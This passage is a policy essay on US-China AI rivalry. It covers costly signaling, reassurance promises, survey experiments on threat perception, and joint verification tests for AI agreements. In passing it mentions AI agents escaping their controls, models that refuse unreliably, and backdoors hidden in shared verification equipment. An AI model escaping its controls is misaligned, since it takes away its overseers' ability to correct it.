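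Trump rejected guardrails in September and announced joint ones in November. He may have come to see AI as more dangerous or China as more willing to deal, or he may have wanted a success to announce at the summit. Amodei's September argument, like Anthropic's paper in May, was about what China could do with a lead in AI, so evidence that Chinese leaders also feared losing control of AI would not have addressed it. That evidence should matter more to Americans who want strict verification because they think Beijing sees AI only as a prize.

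Shared alarm could also make the rivalry worse. People who believe AI is powerful enough to escape human control have reason to think it is powerful enough to change the balance of power. A Chinese official persuaded by American warnings might therefore care more about the American lead and find a proposal to slow down more threatening. Fear of losing control makes restraint more attractive only if the official also expects the United States to hold back. In September Amodei asked China to expect the United States to hold back, while asking Washington to tighten its controls on China.

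## Which signals could correct the misreadings

A government can correct a rival's misreading only by doing something that a state with the suspected aims probably wouldn't do. Few actions by the Cold War superpowers, or by Washington and Beijing since, have met that standard. Brezhnev gave up nothing by warning about nuclear war, and Soviet scientists could not verify Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons. Washington's decision to allow sales of H200 chips to China was consistent with either pursuing dominance or abandoning it.

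Beijing's reluctance to buy those chips was better evidence that it did not expect the race to end within months, because Beijing was probably not trying to influence Americans. Jervis called such behaviour an index, as opposed to a signal, which a government sends to influence an observer.

### Four ways to pay for a signal

A costly signal is an act that a state with hostile aims would lose too much by imitating. In 1997 James Fearon described two kinds, tying hands and sinking costs. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), Quek argued that there are four, depending on whether the sender bears the cost now or later and whether its later conduct changes that cost.

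- *Tying hands* costs nothing now but makes a promise expensive to break. An American president could publicly pledge never to use AI to disable China's nuclear deterrent, and would face a scandal for breaking the pledge.
- *Sunk costs* come at once, and the sender can't recover them. A government could destroy 50,000 advanced chips in front of foreign witnesses.
- *Installment costs* come later, whatever the sender does. Quek's example is the upkeep of American nuclear weapons at a foreign base, which might cost $260 million a year. A government that built a permanent monitoring centre for foreign inspectors would similarly have to keep paying for it.
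- *Reducible costs* come at once, but the sender can earn some of them back by acting as it said it would. A state that builds bomb shelters spends money now and loses fewer people if it fights. For AI, a government could move chips to a neutral country and use them remotely for as long as it kept its word.

In Quek's experiments, every kind of signal made the sender more credible when its cost was high. When the cost was low, only signals with reducible costs did better than a costless statement. This suggests that small gestures such as Anthropic's six-week training delay, which is mostly a sunk cost, may add little credibility. However, Quek's theory mainly concerns threats, and people may judge promises of restraint differently.

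Governments also rarely spend money only to send a signal. Dan Altman and Quek found almost no clear-cut cases of such sunk-cost signals in the research literature, according to the University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* page. States preferred to spend on things that would help them win a war or make it less costly. A government is therefore more likely to pay for monitoring equipment, which it can use, than to destroy chips. In another experiment, Quek found that determined players were more likely to sink costs, but their opponents did not back down as those players expected. Washington could make the same mistake by assuming that Beijing had understood a concession just because it was expensive.

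Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied the four kinds of signal to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 CSET report. One of their examples was Anthropic's decision to delay releasing its chatbot Claude, even though this meant giving up a chance to reach the market before OpenAI's ChatGPT. Toner was on OpenAI's board, and the comparison angered the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, shortly before the board briefly dismissed him. People in the same industry can disagree over whether a delay deserves credit, and a foreign government will find it even harder to judge.

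### Promising not to use an advantage

Patell and Guest ask whether the United States could convince a rival that it would not "trample" other countries even if it had a decisive strategic advantage. They define trampling as using such an advantage to threaten another country's survival. They argue that reassurance would serve American interests by making a preventive war less likely.

They describe two obstacles to a credible American promise. The first, the power-shift problem, is that the promise has to hold in a future where the United States is far stronger than it is now. A penalty that looks severe today might be trivial to a country that AI had made many times richer. The second, the type-shift problem, is that a government's aims can change. A Chinese official who trusts the present administration still has to worry about the next one, and about what any administration would want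 once nobody could stop it.

Their model shows why sunk costs work badly as signals here. Suppose that trampling China would be worth 100 to an aggressive American government and nothing to a restrained one, and that either would lose 30 in a preventive war. If the United States can avoid the war by giving up 20 as a signal, both kinds of government will do so. If the signal requires giving up 40, the restrained government would rather face the war, while the aggressive one will still send the signal because it expects to gain 100 later. Raising the sunk cost therefore deters the restrained government, which China has less reason to fear.

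Tying hands could work if the penalty for trampling were at least 100, because an aggressive government would then have nothing to gain from it. China would still not know which kind of government it faced, but it wouldn't need to. Such a large penalty would be hard to find. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival, especially if the United States benefited, and a country with overwhelming power might not care what others thought of it. The penalty would probably not be zero, though, since Quek has found experimentally that leaders lose public support when they enter a conflict after promising not to.

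A foreclosure guarantee would avoid the need for a penalty by making trampling impossible. For example, the United States could build only AI systems that were unable to design certain weapons, or that refused to. Patell and Guest see several problems:

- Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably.
- China would have to confirm that the systems it knew about had the limit, and that there were no others.
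- A system built for ordinary science might invent something that could be used as a weapon without it.
- A limited system might help to build a successor that had no limit.

A limit that passed from each system to the next might solve the last problem, but it would make it harder for people to correct a system with the wrong goals. Patell and Guest also discuss weapons that could fire only after an enemy attack. These would reassure China only if they made up most of the American arsenal and neither side could fool their sensors.

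The United States could put chips in escrow in a neutral country, which could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. The chips could stay there indefinitely, so the United States couldn't wait until they were returned and then attack. But the United States might take them by force, and nobody knows how many chips would be enough. Because AI could make most assets less scarce, Patell and Guest suggest adding something AI couldn't produce more of, such as prized historical artefacts. They admit the idea is far outside anything governments would now consider.

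Reassurance becomes much easier if China doubts that anyone can win a decisive advantage. Suppose that war would do China 30 units of harm and being trampled would do it 100, so it would fight if it thought trampling more than 30% likely. If Chinese leaders were certain that the United States would get the advantage, and 80% sure that it would use the advantage to trample China, American promises would have to bring that 80% below 30%. Now suppose they thought such an advantage only 60% likely to be possible and, if possible, 70% likely to go to the United States. The risk of being trampled would be 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 34%, and American promises would only have to bring the 80% below about 71%.

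American leaders can make their own promises less effective by describing AI as a race that will settle everything. If Chinese leaders believe that description, it will take much stronger promises to reassure them.

Patell and Guest hope several modest measures together might be enough in the easier case. The United States could appoint officials with a record of restraint, require the president to consult Congress before a first strike, and write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that tell AI models how to behave. Some measures could backfire. If the Pentagon announced special rules for weapons invented by AI, Chinese officials might conclude that such weapons were coming. China would need different measures because it has no independent legislature to hold its leaders to a promise.

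### Whether people change their minds

Even a well-designed signal fails if the people receiving it do not revise their beliefs. *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (2024), by Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek, tested the popular remedy of imagining the other side's point of view, using parallel survey experiments in China and the United States. Respondents in both countries showed the thinking behind a security dilemma, especially in China. Taking the other side's perspective did change which policies people supported, but it often made them favour escalation. It was liable to backfire when they felt that the rival threatened their identity or goals. Americans who try to see AI as Beijing does may therefore come to see China as a more determined opponent.

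Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, surveyed the American and Chinese publics in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They reminded people of nuclear deterrence, trade, the difference between offensive and defensive weapons, and the fact that the other side feels threatened too. Scholars expect these considerations to reduce fear, but none of the reminders easily reduced people's sense of threat.

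*Perspective Taking through Partisan Eyes* reports a slightly better result from another experiment, with 6,292 respondents. Encouraging people to consider another country's perspective modestly raised their support for international agreements on climate change or nuclear weapons, but only among those with weak party loyalties. The effect was similar whether the partner country was China or India, which suggests that hostility to China was not the main obstacle.

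Prior views also affect how people interpret costly signals. In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) used two survey experiments about the 2015 Iran nuclear deal to study how Americans responded to signals of reassurance. People who had needed the least reassurance changed their minds most, so the signals widened the divide in public opinion. An AI treaty could face the same problem in the Senate, where it would need a two-thirds majority. A Chinese concession might please senators who already wanted a deal without persuading the sceptics.

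In laboratory work by Yoder and Haynes, participants cooperated less than theory predicted, and how much they cooperated depended heavily on their prior trust in each other. Feelings also matter. Chubb (2026), in *Intuitive deterrence theorists…with feelings?*, found that dislike of China predicted higher estimates of its resolve about as strongly as beliefs about its military and economic power did. According to *The Damocles Delusion*, feeling that their own country is powerful makes people rely more on gut feeling and therefore see more threats. If so, Chinese leaders may grow more fearful as China catches up, and a comfortable American lead may not calm Washington.

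These experiments mostly tested ordinary citizens, but officials may not be very different. Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental treatments given to both political elites and the public, and concluded that scholars had exaggerated the gap between them. Chinese and American leaders both make most of their big decisions with a group of advisers, but this may not help. In an experiment by Carly Wayne, Kertzer and others, groups began with higher estimates of an opponent's resolve than individuals did and then revised them less when they received new information.

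Keren Yarhi-Milo, with Kertzer and Jonathan Renshon, ran an experiment on members of Israel's parliament and found that both tying hands and sinking costs made an adversary look more resolved. The members' judgments of a signal's credibility depended on their general outlook on foreign policy, not their military or political experience. In her book *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), Yarhi-Milo compared how Britain viewed Nazi Germany with how the Carter and Reagan administrations viewed the Soviet Union. She found that leaders relied on personal impressions and on evidence that fit their existing beliefs, while intelligence agencies mainly watched military capabilities.

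An American president might judge Chinese intentions from a dinner with Xi, while the intelligence agencies judge them by counting data centres. A friendly summit would do little to reassure the agencies, and the president might never hear about a slower build-up of chips. A signal is more likely to correct the misreadings if it involves the leaders and also something that analysts can measure.

Abbe (2026), in *Perceiving a Competitor*, a study for the US Army War College, recommends perspective seeking, which means finding out what a rival thinks and testing one's assumptions against it. Abbe recommends this because Americans are particularly prone to mirror-imaging when they try to imagine a rival's view. For AI, this approach favours meetings and joint experiments over asking officials to be more empathetic.

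### Seven possible signals

Some of the signals in the table would come from Washington, some from Beijing and some from both.

| Signal | Belief it addresses | Who can observe it | Would a state set on dominance also send it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersing compute instead of concentrating it | The sender is sprinting to AGI | Satellites can see large sites, but not what the chips are doing | Unlikely, unless it can train large models across many sites | Scattered chips are harder to count, and may only reflect bad planning |
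| Conditional relief from chip controls | Washington wants to keep China behind for good | Chinese buyers, almost at once | Yes, if it thinks sales create dependence | A new president or Congress can reverse it |
| Dropping the language of dominance | The sender wants to control or exclude its rival | Everyone | Yes, because words are cheap | It shows nothing about secret plans |
| Company training delays | American warnings about AI are a ploy | Mainly the company, unless it opens its records | Possibly, if the delay is short | Other companies keep going |
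| Expert dialogues | Guesses about what the other side fears | The participants and those they report to | Yes, to gain time or information | Experts may not speak for their leaders |
| Incident sharing | The other side hides accidents or uses them as cover | The government that receives the report | It would share minor incidents and hide revealing ones | Nobody can be sure the reports are complete |
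| Joint verification tests | Inspections cannot catch cheating, or are only a cover for spying | Engineers from both countries | Less likely, because the tests would help to expose it later | Success in a test does not oblige anyone to accept inspections |

Dispersing compute would be one of the more informative signals China could send, because a country in a hurry would lose time by doing it. The signal would be weaker if China could not use its chips efficiently in one place anyway. Dispersal could also make a treaty harder to verify, since inspectors can watch a few large sites more easily than hundreds of small ones. China could avoid this problem by keeping the large sites, reserving most of their capacity for ordinary customers, and letting inspectors confirm how much was left for training.

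Relief from chip controls would be more convincing if Congress wrote a schedule for it into law. A president can change a licensing policy quickly but would have to persuade Congress to repeal a law, which would make the relief somewhat harder to reverse. Congress was moving in the opposite direction in early December 2026, so the idea has little chance for now.

Dropping the language of dominance would do some political damage to a US president, particularly one who had promised to win the AI race. Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, reported in September that Chinese experts objected to a "simplistic winner-takes-all lens" on AI. Different language would remove that complaint and help Chinese officials who favoured safety rules make their case at home. It would not persuade sceptics, who would expect a clever rival to hide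 its ambitions, but it would make American promises of restraint easier to believe.

Expert dialogues cost little, but governments have struggled to arrange them. The two countries held official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, and in May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to restart the dialogue. *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026) reports that American officials wanted a joint working group with technical expertise and the authority to negotiate, but that by September AI had to share a meeting with trade. Altman thought an agreement would need only a one-page document. Two governments could probably sign a page quickly and then find that each had understood it differently. A group of engineers who met for years could discover such differences early. Their regular meetings would also help a little with the type-shift problem, because each side could notice when the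 other's aims began to change.

Scientists in the two countries can keep talking when their governments do not. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that American and Chinese researchers collaborate with each other more than researchers from any other two countries do. In 2017 China passed Britain as the main foreign source of co-authors for American papers on AI safety. These contacts could give each government a better idea of what specialists in the other country believe, though not of what that country's leaders would do.

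Sharing an incident is most convincing when the report embarrasses the sender or reveals a weakness. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear explosions. As Bucknall and colleagues explain, the locks were simple enough to describe without giving away weapons secrets, and an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. Even a hostile government could have shared the designs for that reason, so Soviet leaders gained evidence that Americans feared accidents but little about what else Americans wanted. Reports of AI agents escaping their controls would probably have the same limited but useful effect.

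### Joint tests on the model of 1988

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the Senate had still not approved it in the 1980s. American officials suspected that some Soviet tests had broken the limit and doubted that they could measure the explosions accurately enough from abroad. The Americans wanted to measure them by burying a cable near the bomb and timing how quickly the shock wave crushed it, while the Soviets favoured measuring the tremors from a distance.

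In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each tried their methods on the other's territory. Soviet scientists measured an explosion in Nevada in August, and American scientists measured one at Semipalatinsk, Kazakhstan, in September. The governments then agreed on a new verification protocol that allowed both methods, and the treaty came into force in 1990.

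The experiment gave each country's engineers measurements that did not depend on the other government's word. But it probably did not create the political will for an agreement. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had signed their treaty on intermediate-range missiles the year before, so relations were already improving. Both governments had also agreed on the 150-kiloton limit long before they tested ways to verify it, while the United States and China have not agreed on any limit on AI.

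Work on verification may be able to start before governments agree on a limit. Daley points to the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods that governments later included in the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests. AI changes too fast for that schedule, so Daley proposes short rounds of testing that could start unofficially or in each country separately. Engineers would measure what a monitoring system detects, how quickly it gives warning and what secrets it leaks. Researchers have already measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, though not against a government trying hard to spy. Bucknall and colleagues consider verification one of the safer subjects for rivals to study together, but warn that a partner could hide a backdoor in jointly built equipment.

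Each country could set aside a small data centre with no secret work in it. The hosts would run a mixture of permitted and forbidden training jobs, and visiting engineers would try to identify the forbidden ones from the records both countries had agreed to share. A separate team would try to extract trade secrets from the same records. Both governments could then debate figures for how often the engineers detected forbidden jobs and how much secret information the records revealed.

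Suppose the visitors caught 18 of 20 forbidden runs. The best estimate of the detection rate would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 68% to 99%. Even the low end is well above the 32% that deters cheating in Gan's main example, but the result would not satisfy a government that insisted on 99%. To show a rate that high with 95% confidence, the visitors would have to catch about 300 forbidden runs without missing one. Even then, a real cheat might use a trick that nobody had tried in the tests, or a data centre that inspectors didn't know about.

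Joint tests would reveal little about whether Chinese leaders think AI is decisive or whether Americans want permanent dominance. Their main advantage is that the two governments could make progress without settling either question. The tests might also provide indirect evidence, because a government that planned to cheat would have reason to refuse them or to keep its best engineers away. Refusal alone would be weak evidence, since an honest government might also refuse for fear of spying.

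### What would show that Beijing believes in a decisive race

Washington also needs to know what would count as evidence that China is racing. The most useful test is whether Beijing gives up long-term goals for speed. If Beijing expects decades of industrial competition, it will protect its own chipmakers, spread AI through its economy and win foreign users with free models. It has reason to sacrifice all of these goals if it instead expects a single decisive contest within a few years.

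Five changes would be strong evidence, especially if several happened together:

- The state takes advanced chips away from commercial customers and gives them to one or two laboratories. In 2026 it was doing nothing of the kind for DeepSeek.
- Beijing stops protecting Huawei and helps the chosen laboratories buy or smuggle every foreign chip they can get.
- The leading laboratories stop publishing their best models and methods, and their senior researchers stop travelling or giving talks. Limits on model exports alone would be weaker evidence, because they could have a commercial purpose.
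- The government pays for training runs so expensive that no company could expect to recover the cost.
- China hardens its largest data centres against attack and prepares to disrupt American ones. A government that expected the winner to dominate, and feared that it would lose, would want some way to stop the leader.

The first four signals could also come from a belief that AGI is near and very valuable. The fifth is stronger evidence of a belief that AGI would be decisive, though cautious military planners might prepare such attacks for an ordinary war over Taiwan. Intercepted discussions among top leaders would be better evidence than any of these, if American intelligence could get and trust them.

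Other developments deserve much less weight, such as Chinese leaders mentioning AGI in more speeches, a company announcing that it is building superintelligence, or a Chinese model matching the best American one. All of these could happen even if the Chinese government saw AI mainly as a useful industry.

Analysts also need to ask whether several indicators have a common cause. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 15% chance that Beijing believes in a decisive race, then sees three changes, each three times as likely if Beijing believes this as if it doesn't. If the changes are independent, the estimate should rise to about 83%. But if all three followed from a single decision, such as a campaign to cope with tighter American chip controls, they might count as only one, and the estimate should rise to about 35%. An analyst at 83% might be justified in treating China as a determined racer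 in negotiations, while one at 35% would mainly have reason to look for more evidence.

The same analyst must also be willing to lower the estimate. Suppose American intelligence would notice a concentration of chips within a year 60% of the time if Beijing believed in a decisive race, and 20% of the time if it did not. After a year with no sign of one, the estimate should fall from 15% to about 8%. It should fall less if the analyst thinks China could hide the chips.
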